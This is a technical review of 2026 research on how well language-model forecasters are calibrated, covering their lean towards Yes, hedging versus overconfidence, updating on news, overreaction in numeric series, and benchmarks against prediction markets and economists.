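Differences between generations of models can't fully explain the contrast with the Metaculus results, because both studies tested GPT-4o. It overstated the probability of Yes on Metaculus but favoured No on the scientific questions. These results are compatible, because a forecaster that gives 35% to every event when only 25% happen is ten points too high on average, yet will always answer No if it has to choose between Yes and No. How often a model answers No therefore doesn't show whether its probabilities are too low.

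The choice of questions also makes reasonable caution look like bias. One question was whether a method would show that a certain kind of drug strengthens the painkilling effects of morphine and fentanyl without increasing their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 sensibly answered No because such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by the deadline. The correct answer was Yes only because Wu and colleagues had built the question from a paper reporting that finding. Most equally specific claims, chosen without knowing the results, would probably not come true. The altered questions have a different weakness, because somebody else may have shown a claim to be true even if the paper doesn't support it.

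The models also predicted that the advances would appear later than they did, with median errors ranging from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. But the data could include only advances that had appeared by March 2026. Like scoring questions before their deadlines, this selection favours forecasters who expected the fastest progress.

More tellingly, most of the predicted dates clustered around a few dates. The selection of papers can't explain why a model would expect unrelated discoveries at the same time, so the models were probably giving default answers. Always guessing the average true date would have scored better than any of the models, though nobody could have known that average in advance.

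Wu and colleagues also asked about events that had not yet happened. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well AI systems use a computer, was 79.6%. It reached 83% in May, sooner than all the models had predicted. This question avoids the selection problem, but it is only one case.

The wording of a question affects how accurate forecasts are, as well as whether they are too high or too low. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5.1 agent with web search answer ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, along with versions that asked about the opposite events. Its Brier score was 0.152 on the originals and a worse 0.176 on the opposites. A coherent forecaster's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1, so its squared errors, and therefore its Brier score, would be the same on both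 sets.

### Does alignment training make forecasts more optimistic?

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, use opposite wordings to measure bias without waiting for outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios about subjects such as exams, business and health. They asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure, both as percentages. The score for each scenario is

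skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

and a coherent model scores zero. Fourteen models had positive average scores, from 4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7.

Cho and Koshiyama call positive scores optimistic and negative ones pessimistic, but those labels don't fit the formula. If the true chance of success is 60%, a model that gives 90% to success and 10% to failure is far too optimistic, yet it scores zero. A model that gives 60% to both scores +20, although its only mistake is to overstate the chance of failure. A positive score means that the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, so it is closer to a measure of how far a model leans towards Yes. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave average probabilities of about 57% for success and about 56% for failure.

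On this reading, the results fit those for scientific questions. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3, the two models that favoured Yes there, have skews of +10.0 and +13.1. But the scenarios are invented, so there are no outcomes to check the models' accuracy against. Cho and Koshiyama also excluded answers of exactly 50%, so the results are of little use for measuring hedging.

Post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into an assistant, can change how strongly a model leans towards Yes, but the direction depends on the model family. In a comparison of eleven models before and after post-training, the skew fell in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family, by 6 to 16 points, and rose in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family, by 15 to 41 points. For Qwen3-14B it went from +16.1 to −0.1, and for Llama-3.1-70B from −3.1 to +12.2. Two of the Llama models gave usable answers only about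 60% of the time before post-training, so the sizes of their changes are less certain. Post-training also includes much besides alignment, so the comparison can't show which part caused the changes.

Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism lowered its average estimate by 3.6 percentage points, about a third of its skew. Supplying a base rate worked better. When a scenario stated, for example, that 25% of applicants are accepted, all the models gave that figure as their estimate and the skew disappeared. Real questions seldom come with such an exact rate, but including the best available one in the prompt takes little effort.

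### Do models hedge, or are they overconfident?

*AIA Forecaster* reports that language models hedge, giving probabilities too close to 50%. For example, they may forecast 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. The paper gives post-training with human feedback as the likely cause. Changing the prompt mostly failed to fix the problem, but using Platt scaling to move the probabilities away from 50% lowered the Brier score. The largest gains came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%.

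However, those forecasts were averages of ten runs. An average can underreact and need correcting even if each run uses its own evidence well. Suppose two runs start from 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that on its own justifies 70%. Both runs should forecast 70%, so their average is also 70%. If the two pieces are independent given the outcome, a forecaster with both would multiply the odds, turning 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or 84%.

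A later result, partly from the same laboratory, fits this explanation. Yuan and colleagues applied the same scaling constant, √3, to single forecasts from their GPT-5.1 agent, and the Brier score worsened by 1.7%, from 0.152 to 0.154. Averaging ten runs without scaling improved the score by 6.6%. The model and questions also differ from those in the earlier report, so the two results don't cleanly compare averages with single runs. Still, users can't assume that a correction that helped one system will help the next.

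Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, found instead that models were overconfident, giving raw probabilities too far from 50%. They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a similar finding from 300 questions on the market Kalshi, where most models did worse than a forecaster using only the base rate.

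How much information a model has may help explain the disagreement. A forecast of 90% can be reasonable after a thorough search but too high without one. The agent in *AIA Forecaster* searched the news and combined ten runs, while Dai and colleagues only prompted each model for a probability.

Platt scaling can correct either fault, and a lean towards Yes as well. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses the form

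corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b + source adjustment

The correction moves probabilities away from 50% if a is above 1 and towards 50% if a is below 1. The constant b raises or lowers all of them. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, for example, 70% becomes 59% and 30% becomes 21%. The source adjustment allows for differences between question sources, such as Metaculus and a data series. The correction in *AIA Forecaster* uses only a, so it can't remove a general lean towards Yes.

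Dai and colleagues compared standard Platt scaling with their own Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a small language model that reads the question and the original forecast, then estimates a range of plausible probabilities for the event. The average of that range is the corrected forecast. They trained the model on outcomes and on how widely human forecasts varied, so it can correct two forecasts of 70% differently.

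For Claude Sonnet 4, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, and the new calibrator lowered it to 0.125. The calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.104 to 0.034 with Platt scaling and to 0.027 with the calibrator. The human crowd still did much better, with a Brier score of 0.061.

The corrections were less reliable on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, which had supplied none of the training data. For Qwen3-32B, Platt scaling raised the calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148 and made the Brier score worse. The new calibrator lowered the error to 0.059. Platt scaling may have failed because it applied the base rate learned from the original platforms to Kalshi.

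These findings may not fully apply to the newest systems. The clearest evidence that real forecasts lean towards Yes comes from GPT-4o and other older models. Dai and colleagues' evidence of overconfidence also comes from older models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3. The studies of scientific questions and paired scenarios include models from early 2026, such as GPT-5.4. None of these results covers a model released since July 2026.

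*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) tested a frontier model's forecasts of whether it would settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its probabilities averaged 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Still, in 71% of the possible pairs of one conjecture it settled and one it didn't, the model had given the settled one a higher probability. A research manager could therefore have used the forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

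## Do AI forecasters update too little when news arrives?

Several recent experiments suggest that AI forecasters often fail to keep up with events, but they seldom show why. An agent may read an important article and change its forecast too little, which is underreaction. Or it may never find the article, in which case it can fall behind and still pass every test based on its own revisions. Users can correct for underreaction by making each of the agent's revisions larger, but an agent that misses articles needs a better search.

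Most of the evidence comes from measures related to the classical tests rather than the tests themselves. The main exception is a regression, but it is about how models reason instead of how they respond to news.

### Small models and single headlines

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built the EvolveCast benchmark from 203 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. They treated each substantial comment on a question as a sign that something had happened, searched for articles from the week before it, and kept the one most similar to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs. Each model forecast once as of the question's date and again as of the article's date, this time with the headline in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues then compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast.

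The models mostly moved too little by this standard, and often in the wrong direction. They had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading agents. For each pair, the community's forecast had risen, fallen or stayed the same, so guessing at random among the three would have been right a third of the time. The best model's probabilities matched the community's direction 35% of the time, and those of the largest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, matched it 34% of the time. When asked only whether the news should raise, lower or not change the forecast, the largest model agreed with the community almost 49% of the time. The headlines therefore contained useful information, and the models lost much of it when they turned it into probabilities.

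The answer format probably explains part of that loss. The models gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so the smallest change they could report was about ten percentage points, whereas any change in the community's forecast counted as a move. If a headline shifted a model's estimate by four points, the model could report only no change or a change that was much too large.

The comparison with the community is also uneven. The community's change covers everything that happened between the question's date and the article's date, but the model saw only one headline, which will often justify a smaller update than several months of news. Yuan and colleagues checked this by supplying the whole series of news items in order. Agreement fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 34% to 30% for the largest one. The missing news therefore can't be the whole explanation,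 unless models this small handle longer prompts badly.

The benchmark judges models against the human community's forecasts, not against outcomes. Yuan and colleagues defend this choice by noting that an event with a 60% chance deserves a forecast of 60%, even if it later happens. That is a good reason not to judge a single revision by its outcome, but outcomes over many questions can show whether revisions were too small. If the community overreacts to headlines, a model that revises its forecasts less may be more accurate. The sizes of the changes are also hard to compare because the benchmark rescales the community's probabilities, so a rise from 50% to 90% becomes a rise from 0.50 to 0.70.

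Model size seems to affect the kind of error. When asked only which direction the forecast should move, the two larger DeepSeek models predicted no change too often, while the smallest often predicted a rise when the community forecast had not moved. Results from models this small are therefore a poor guide to how a frontier agent reacts to news.

### Can reasoning entrench a first guess?

A model can also change its forecast while it reasons, before any news arrives. *Martingale Score* measured such changes in six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned step by step about three kinds of question: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions posted on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a research paper. The regression is

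change in belief = β₀ + M × starting belief + remainder

The martingale property implies that M is zero for a rational forecaster. If M is positive, high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, so the first guess becomes entrenched. On forecasting questions, M averaged 0.037 per reasoning step. At that rate, forecasts of 80% and 20% would move 0.037 × 60 = 2.2 points further apart in one step. If M were the same at every step, the gap would grow from 60 points to 72 after five steps.

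M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. On forecasting questions, it was positive in all 18 combinations and significantly so in 15. However, a third of the combinations used a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief. On forecasting questions, M averaged 0.031 with no special prompt and 0.018 with a prompt that urged critical thinking. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead of reasoning alone, M was never significantly different from zero.

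Random noise can't explain the positive scores, because it pushes M below zero. A more serious alternative is that the models' first forecasts are too close to 50%, in which case reasoning that improves them would also make M positive. But the setups with larger M also had worse Brier scores, which counts against this explanation.

A bigger difficulty is that these probabilities came from a judge model, usually GPT-4o, rather than from the models under test. The judge read each chain of reasoning and assigned a probability after every step. It was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so M partly measures how easily another model's arguments persuade GPT-4o. Three other models and two people also acted as judges, and their probabilities correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. The judges were therefore fairly consistent, but they may all have been persuaded by the same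 one-sided arguments.

Even a perfectly measured M would not show how a model responds to news. A model whose reasoning moves its forecast from 70% to 85% may or may not later give too little weight to a report that points the other way. *Martingale Score* covers only forecast changes during reasoning and leaves the response to outside evidence for later research.

### Controlled tests of repeated updating

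Experiments with artificial data make errors easier to identify, because the experimenter knows how a rational forecaster would respond. Suppose a model sees ten tosses of a coin that may be biased and gives the probability that the next toss will be heads. The model then generates the next toss itself, adds it to the list and gives a new probability. An invented toss contains no information about the real coin, so the probability should on average stay the same, and any systematic drift is an error by the model.

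*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies this kind of check to the probabilities that a model computes internally, so random variation in its written answers can't be mistaken for a change of belief. It cites Falck and colleagues, who found in 2024 that modern language models broke the martingale property in experiments with simulated data. Filbry and colleagues found that models updating within a prompt generally violate Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They are more hopeful about agents that can hand the calculation to suitable tools.

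Updating also seems to get worse as an interaction goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared how models' beliefs changed over games of several rounds with the changes Bayes' rule required. The two matched fairly well in early rounds but less well later. In the early rounds, the beliefs researchers read from inside the models were closer to the rational ones than the beliefs the models stated.

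That experiment measured updating with a correlation, which can't distinguish underreaction from overreaction. A model that always changed its beliefs by half as much as it should would still correlate perfectly with the rational changes, but a regression slope would reveal the error. Good updating in a game also doesn't guarantee good forecasts, because a forecaster must work out what its revised beliefs imply for the event it is forecasting.

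### Following the news for three months

The experiments closest to real use let an agent follow events as they unfold. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from 24 December 2025 to 28 March 2026 one day at a time. Agents could search about seven million archived articles published up to the simulated date and revise their forecasts whenever they wished. They faced 330 questions drawn from Al Jazeera articles, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's prime minister, with no fixed list of answers. For each question, an agent could name up to five answers with probabilities. Its score ranged from 1 for certainty in the right answer to −1 for certainty in a wrong one, and making no forecast scored 0.

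In early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models hardly updated their forecasts. They submitted them on the first day and then skipped from one day to the next, so Goel and colleagues added instructions encouraging them to revise. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, took thousands of actions and finished with the right answer as its first choice on about 25% of the questions.

In one experiment, every agent started with the forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. Most of them improved on these forecasts, but none reached a score of 0 by the end, even though feedback showed them that their scores were negative. When GPT-5.5 made its own starting forecasts, it had a positive score from the first day, so the poor starting forecasts held the agents back for three months.

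That could be underreaction or neglect. An agent with 330 open questions has to decide which ones to look at, and a wrong forecast that it never revisits stays wrong, however well the agent handles evidence. Scores rose much faster on the 46 questions that every agent revised at least once. This favours neglect, although those questions probably also had the clearest news.

Another experiment has the same ambiguity. Goel and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 each question separately, one day before its answer became known, with no earlier forecast to build on. Its first choice was right 31.2% of the time, compared with 24.8% when it had followed the news day by day, a difference of about 21 questions. Its probability score did not improve significantly. The higher accuracy may also have come from handling one question at a time, which the daily routine did not allow.

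The clearest violation of rationality appeared when Goel and colleagues had GPT-5.5 keep forecasting for the full three months with only the articles available on the first day. It kept revising its forecasts and became steadily more confident, until its score fell below zero. Without news, a rational forecaster's probabilities should change only because deadlines are approaching. The growing confidence resembles the entrenchment that *Martingale Score* found during reasoning, and this result doesn't depend on a judge model.

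An agent's own notes may make it update too little, though they can also keep it from overreacting. Goel and colleagues saw agents treat their earlier explanations as established facts, which led to overconfident mistakes. Yet agents that could not keep notes did worse. When a search returned only weak or old articles, agents with notes often kept a sensible earlier forecast, while those without them reasoned from scratch and jumped to a plausible but unsupported answer.

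### Does an earlier forecast hold an agent back?

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, tested the effect of notes more directly. They replayed 230 Polymarket events that opened and closed between March and May 2026, and asked 12 models for forecasts on the same series of dates. In one version, the model started afresh on every date. In another, it received a notebook containing its earlier assessment, the supporting evidence and any open questions. In a third, it had no research tools. They ran each model four times for each date and version.

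Most of the events had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier score adds up the squared errors over all of an event's outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. Spreading the probability evenly across the outcomes would have scored 0.771. The table shows the average scores early and late in an event's life.

| Forecaster | First third | Last third | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents without research tools | about 0.77 | about 0.77 | almost none |
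| Agents with tools, starting afresh | 0.670 | 0.606 | 0.064 |
| Agents with tools and a notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.059 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.597 | 0.438 | 0.159 |

The average improvement of agents with a notebook differed by only 0.005 from that of agents without one. If earlier forecasts held agents back, those with a notebook should have improved much less. Over all dates, the notebook improved the scores of six models and worsened those of the other six, though it made forecasting cheaper. The strong anchoring in *FutureSim* may therefore have come from the number of questions or from starting with another model's bad forecasts, rather than from carrying a forecast forward.

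The agents did respond to news. Ye and colleagues estimated how much new evidence had appeared between two dates by counting the newly dated entries in other models' notebooks. The score of the agents that started afresh improved by an average of 0.007 from one date to the next where there was least new evidence, and by 0.071 where there was most. Models that recorded more of the new evidence also improved more over an event, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 12 models. The number of searches correlated more weakly with improvement, at 0.31, so finding relevant articles seems to have mattered more than searching often. These correlations are only suggestive, because there were just 12 models and the notes were self-reported.

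Even so, the agents improved only 40% as much as the market, and their disadvantage grew from 0.073 to 0.168. This doesn't show that they updated too little, because they may have learned less than the traders. For a forecaster that uses its information perfectly, the expected improvement in the Brier score equals the reduction in uncertainty, so a forecaster that learns less should improve less on average. The traders could use any source, including social media and live broadcasts, while the agents had an archive of English-language news articles.

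The selection of events and dates also favoured the market. Ye and colleagues included an event only if its price on balance moved towards the eventual outcome, or moved a great deal. Events whose prices drifted the wrong way were therefore more likely to be left out, which makes the market's improvement look larger than it would on a random set of events. They also preferred dates on which the price had just moved sharply. Traders had already reacted to the news by then, but the archive may not yet have contained it.

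### Why agents lose ground to markets

Other evidence on timing comes from Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, who collected 150 yes-or-no markets from the exchange Kalshi and chose five points in the life of each, from just after it opened to just before it closed. Ten models made a fresh forecast at each point, with and without web search, and never saw the price. The score compares the model with the price at that moment:

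skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score)

A positive value means the model was more accurate than the market. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 began at +0.167, fell to −0.136 halfway through and ended at −0.829, when its Brier score was 1.83 times the market's. GPT-5.2 went from +0.085 to −0.960. Four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened, but none did just before it closed.

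This decline doesn't show that the models failed to update. The skill score depends on the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, and when a market is close to resolving, its price is often near 0 or 1, so the market's score is close to zero. If the market's score fell from 0.20 to 0.03, then at Claude's skill values the model's score would fall from 0.167 to 0.055. Its forecasts would be much more accurate, yet its skill would drop from +0.167 to −0.829.

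The comparison with models that could not search shows that late news did reach the agents. Just before the close, searching raised the skill of all ten models, by between 0.73 and 1.71. Without it, Claude's Brier score would have been about 3.2 times the market's. But in six of the 50 combinations of model and date, the model forecast better without search. In political markets, GPT-5.2 almost matched the price without search (−0.005) and did much worse with it (−0.484). An agent that forecasts worse after searching may be overreacting to weak articles. Lee and colleagues report no confidence intervals, so a single figure like this could also be due to chance.

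Models did best when traders were unsure. Seven of the ten beat prices that were within ten points of 50%. When Claude disagreed with one of these prices by more than 20 points, it won 81% of the time. It won only 20% of disagreements that large when the price was below 10% or above 90%. An official who can see both a model's forecast and the market price could therefore give the model more weight when traders are unsure and follow the price when they are nearly certain.

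In individual cases, agents have updated both later and earlier than the market. In *FutureSim*, GPT-5.5's forecasts for Nepal's next prime minister followed Polymarket's prices with a short delay, which Goel and colleagues attribute to the archive's lack of social media posts. GPT-5.5's forecasts moved before the market price on the Super Bowl and the second round of Portugal's presidential election, but it did relatively badly on the Grammy awards and a British by-election.

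### Do current agents underreact?

Current agents fall behind events, but nobody has shown that they give too little weight to the evidence they find. The direct evidence of small revisions comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Frontier agents neglect old forecasts, miss articles and become more confident without news, and some of these faults would look like underreaction if we saw only the final scores. In laboratory searches, however, Akke and colleagues found that models overreacted to new data, especially to the first results.

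The Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression of forecast errors on forecast revisions could answer this question, and benchmarks such as *Forecast-Dojo* already store the forecasts it needs. A positive slope b would point to underreaction and a negative one to overreaction. When an event has several possible outcomes, the analyst treats each outcome as a separate observation, coded 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't, and clusters the standard errors by event. Using only the outcome that occurred would be a mistake, because its errors can never be negative.

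With several runs for each date, an analyst can estimate the slope b in two ways. The first takes the revision and the error from the same run. Random noise then pushes b below zero, so a clearly positive b would be strong evidence of underreaction. The second takes the revision from one run and the error from another. Noise no longer pushes b down, but the agent may have found articles in the first run that it missed in the second, which pushes b above zero even if it used the articles perfectly in both. A clearly negative b would then be strong evidence of overreaction. Both methods work better on runs with a notebook, because an agent that starts afresh may lose evidence it found earlier.

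An analyst can test whether agents miss news by adding the change in the market price over the same period to the regression. If b is zero in the original regression but the price change predicts the agent's errors, the agent responds correctly to the information it finds but misses information that traders have. Developers should then improve its search before they try to correct its probabilities.

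Researchers must choose the events without regard to how their prices moved. Keeping only events whose prices moved towards the truth would make upward revisions seem more reliable than they are, and the regression would show underreaction that isn't there.

The sample must also be large enough. Suppose revisions have a standard deviation of ten percentage points and errors vary as much as agent A's did in the earlier example. An analyst would then need about 130 independent revisions to have an 80% chance of detecting an agent that closes only half of each gap (b = 1), and about 2,100 for an agent that closes 80% of each gap (b = 0.25). *Forecast-Dojo* has 567 pairs of successive dates from 230 events, which is enough to detect severe underreaction but not mild underreaction.

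## Do language models overreact when they forecast numbers?

Nobody knows exactly how far a news report should move an agent's forecast, so overreaction to news is hard to measure. Researchers therefore generate series of numbers themselves, so that they know the best possible forecast at every step. In these experiments, some language models overreact as people do, while others come close to the rational forecast. Tests on stock returns, simulated markets and official statistics have also given mixed results, partly because random errors can look like overreaction.

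### A series with a known best forecast

Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Overreaction in Expectations*, had people predict a series in which a computer generated each number from the one before:

x(t) = ρ × x(t−1) + noise

The noise averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 20. The persistence ρ (rho) is the share of one value that carries over to the next. If ρ is 0, past values don't help and the best forecast is always zero. If ρ is 1, the best forecast is the latest value. According to Gao and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment with a language model, about 207 people took part in the main version, and each was given a series with one of six values of ρ. They saw a chart of 40 past values, then predicted the next two values in each of 40 rounds.

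People overreacted to the latest number, most of all when ρ was low and when they forecast further ahead. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the series has just jumped from 0 to 50. The best forecast of the next value is 0.2 × 50 = 10, but someone who treats ρ as 0.6 will predict 30, which is 20 too high on average. One round earlier, when the latest value was 0, the same person forecast 0 for the same value. They have therefore raised their forecast by 30 when they should have raised it by 10, and this upward revision is followed by an average error (actual minus forecast) of −20.

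The Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression detects this negative relation between the forecast error and the revision. In this single step, the error is −0.67 times the revision. Over a long series, the slope would be −0.52 because this person's earlier forecasts would have been exaggerated too.

### Why two replications disagree

Gao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the past 40 values of a series as text and asked how much the series would change over the next one and two periods. The slopes were negative and highly significant at every value of ρ, and most negative at low ρ, as they are for people.

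The table compares these slopes with the spread (standard deviation) of the model's one-step forecasts. Under the equation, rational forecasts have a spread of ρ × 20/√(1 − ρ²), which has no fixed value when ρ is 1. The "after" columns show results for the same model after extra training to reduce overreaction.

| ρ | Spread of rational forecasts | Spread before | Spread after | Slope before | Slope after |
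|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 | −0.45 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 | −0.37 | −0.07 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 | −0.36 | −0.05 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 1 | – | – | – | −0.26 | −0.03 |

Before the extra training, the model's forecasts varied far too much, with a spread five times that of rational forecasts at ρ = 0.2. Two different faults could each produce about the spread in the table. If the model always repeated the latest value, the slopes would rise from −0.50 at ρ = 0 to zero at ρ = 1. If its forecasts were rational apart from random errors with a standard deviation of 20, the slopes would rise from −0.50 to −0.33. Qwen's slopes lie between these two patterns from ρ = 0.2 upwards. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the excess spread was a response to the latest number, and a slope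 nearest zero at high ρ is not by itself evidence of a human-like bias.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, used a measure that separates the two faults better. They regressed each model's forecasts on the latest value, which gives the persistence the model seems to assume. Random errors unrelated to the latest value don't bias this estimate. They showed six models charts of 100 simulated series for each ρ and collected five rounds of forecasts per series.

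The one-step-ahead forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a persistence close to the true one. Those of the smaller models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, implied too much persistence, especially when the true persistence was low, as people's forecasts do. The larger models lost their advantage at longer horizons, and their five-step-ahead forecasts also implied too much persistence.

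Differences in model size and task may explain the two studies' conflicting headline results. Qwen3-32B has 32 billion parameters, while unofficial estimates put the three large models at around a trillion, so Qwen's overreaction fits the pattern among smaller models. Gao and colleagues supplied numbers and asked models to predict the change, so a model that predicted no change would be repeating the latest value. Bini and colleagues supplied charts and asked for the values themselves. Nobody has run one model through both versions of the task, so we can't tell how much each difference matters.

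Size may not be the right explanation either. Bini and colleagues class GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 but give no parameter count for it, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on a test of general knowledge (88.7 against 86.5). All six of their models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

### Can training or prompting remove the bias?

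In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, telling Qwen to act as "a sophisticated rational investor" had almost no effect. A warning that described the bias and told the model to avoid it worked better, moving the slope from −0.26 to −0.15 when ρ was 1, but only from −0.46 to −0.44 when ρ was 0. Giving models more information can also increase their bias. When Bini and colleagues told the large models what form of equation produced the series, the models' one-step forecasts became more biased, although the same information had made no difference to people.

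Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on about 30,000 forecasting prompts, each paired with the rational forecast. The prompts came from 128 new series for each value of ρ. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, usually less than 1% of the total. On series the model had not seen, the slopes moved close to zero and none was statistically significant. The spread of the one-step forecasts also fell close to the rational level.

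The two-step forecasts remained poor. When ρ is 0, the best forecast is zero at any horizon, but the fine-tuned model's two-step forecasts averaged 6.0 and had a spread of 12.1. The regression doesn't detect this fault because it uses only one-step forecast errors. The training and test series came from the same equation with the same six values of ρ, so the experiment doesn't show that the correction would work on other kinds of data.

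### Stock returns

Past returns barely predict a share's next monthly return, so a forecaster who follows recent trends will usually be wrong. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green, Gulen and Zhou) compares ChatGPT-4 with people who rank stocks in an online contest. Like those people, the model favoured stocks that had recently risen and gave the most weight to the latest returns. Its return forecasts were also too optimistic. When asked for ranges that should contain the actual return 80% of the time, it gave ranges that were better calibrated than those people give in surveys, but it was pessimistic about extreme returns, which skewed its forecasts.

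Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B also extrapolated trends when it forecast monthly returns for S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024. To limit leakage, each prompt contained a company's returns over the previous twelve months but no name or date. When the latest month's return was ten percentage points higher, the forecast for the next month was 3.9 points higher, but the actual return for that next month was on average 0.5 points lower.

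They also ran a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression with separate intercepts for each company and month. The slope was −0.07 instead of 1, so stocks with higher forecasts did slightly worse.

Fine-tuning the model on returns from 2001 to 2011 made it predict reversals instead of continued trends. A return ten percentage points higher in the latest month now lowered the forecast by 1.2 points, more than the 0.5 points that the data justified. Fine-tuning also introduced a bias that a test for overreaction alone would miss. Before fine-tuning, the average forecast matched the average return of 1.1% a month. Afterwards it was 2.9%, which was 1.8 percentage points too high.

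### Forecasts that move the price

In financial markets, forecasts can also change the outcome, because people who expect a higher price buy more. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied this in a simulated market with six agents and 50 periods, copied from an earlier experiment with people. An asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so the asset is worth 3/0.05 = 60. The market price is

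price = (average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05

If all six agents expect a price of 100, today's price will be 98.1, so a shared forecast turns out to be nearly right even if it is unfounded. Agents earn more when their forecasts are closer to the price. They know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula that sets the price.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, each in markets of six copies of itself. They ran a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression for every agent and counted how many failed the joint test. They defined a bubble as the price staying above 300 for at least three periods. The table shows five of the models and the people from the original experiment.

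| Forecasters | Agents that failed the test | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 25% | 0% | 61 |
| o3 | 22% | 100% | 810 |
| People | 69% | 83% | 790 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 100% | 919 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 0% | 66 |

The share of agents that failed the test is a poor guide to how far prices strayed from 60. Most GPT-4.1 agents failed, yet their prices stayed close to 60, while few o3 agents failed even though every o3 market had a bubble. Forecasts can be nearly unbiased during a bubble because the price follows them. Gemini 3 Flash passed because every agent predicted 60 and the price was always 60, so there were no errors to test.

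A model that forecasts rationally among copies of itself may also behave differently among other models, so testing it alone may not be enough. When Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs, although only two of the six produced bubbles on their own. In other markets, they placed one Gemini 3 Flash agent among five Qwen3-14B agents. Gemini soon stopped predicting 60 and began to follow the trend, which was sensible because the others were following it. It earned an average of 536 per period, against 388 for the Qwen agents, but perfect forecasts would have earned 1,300. Gemini also made price swings sharper.

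### Live estimates of American statistics

Laboratory series and anonymous stock returns leave out most of the information a real forecaster would use. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LiveMacroEval, a benchmark in which agents with web search estimate 16 American economic indicators, such as inflation, economic growth and house sales. The agents update their estimates every hour until the official figure appears, so they can't have already seen the answer in their training data or search results.

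The main test compared four agents' forecasts with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists, on data for November 2025 to March 2026. The main score gives more weight to indicators that usually move share prices. For each release, Zhao and colleagues calculated how far the agent's estimate differed from the consensus, converted this difference into a predicted move in share prices, and compared that prediction with the actual move around the announcement. The consensus scores 0 by definition, a perfect prediction of the moves scores 1, and a negative score means the agent did worse than the consensus.

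GPT-5 scored +0.004, a statistical tie with the economists. Qwen3-235B scored −0.028, Claude Sonnet 4.5 −0.029 and Qwen3-80B −0.122. GPT-5's tie is not very secure. Its score fell to −0.017 when its median estimate from the day before each release was used instead of its last estimate, and it scored −0.118 in a second test in July and August 2026. The agents made hundreds of thousands of hourly estimates, but these concern few independent outcomes. For example, the main test included only five inflation releases.

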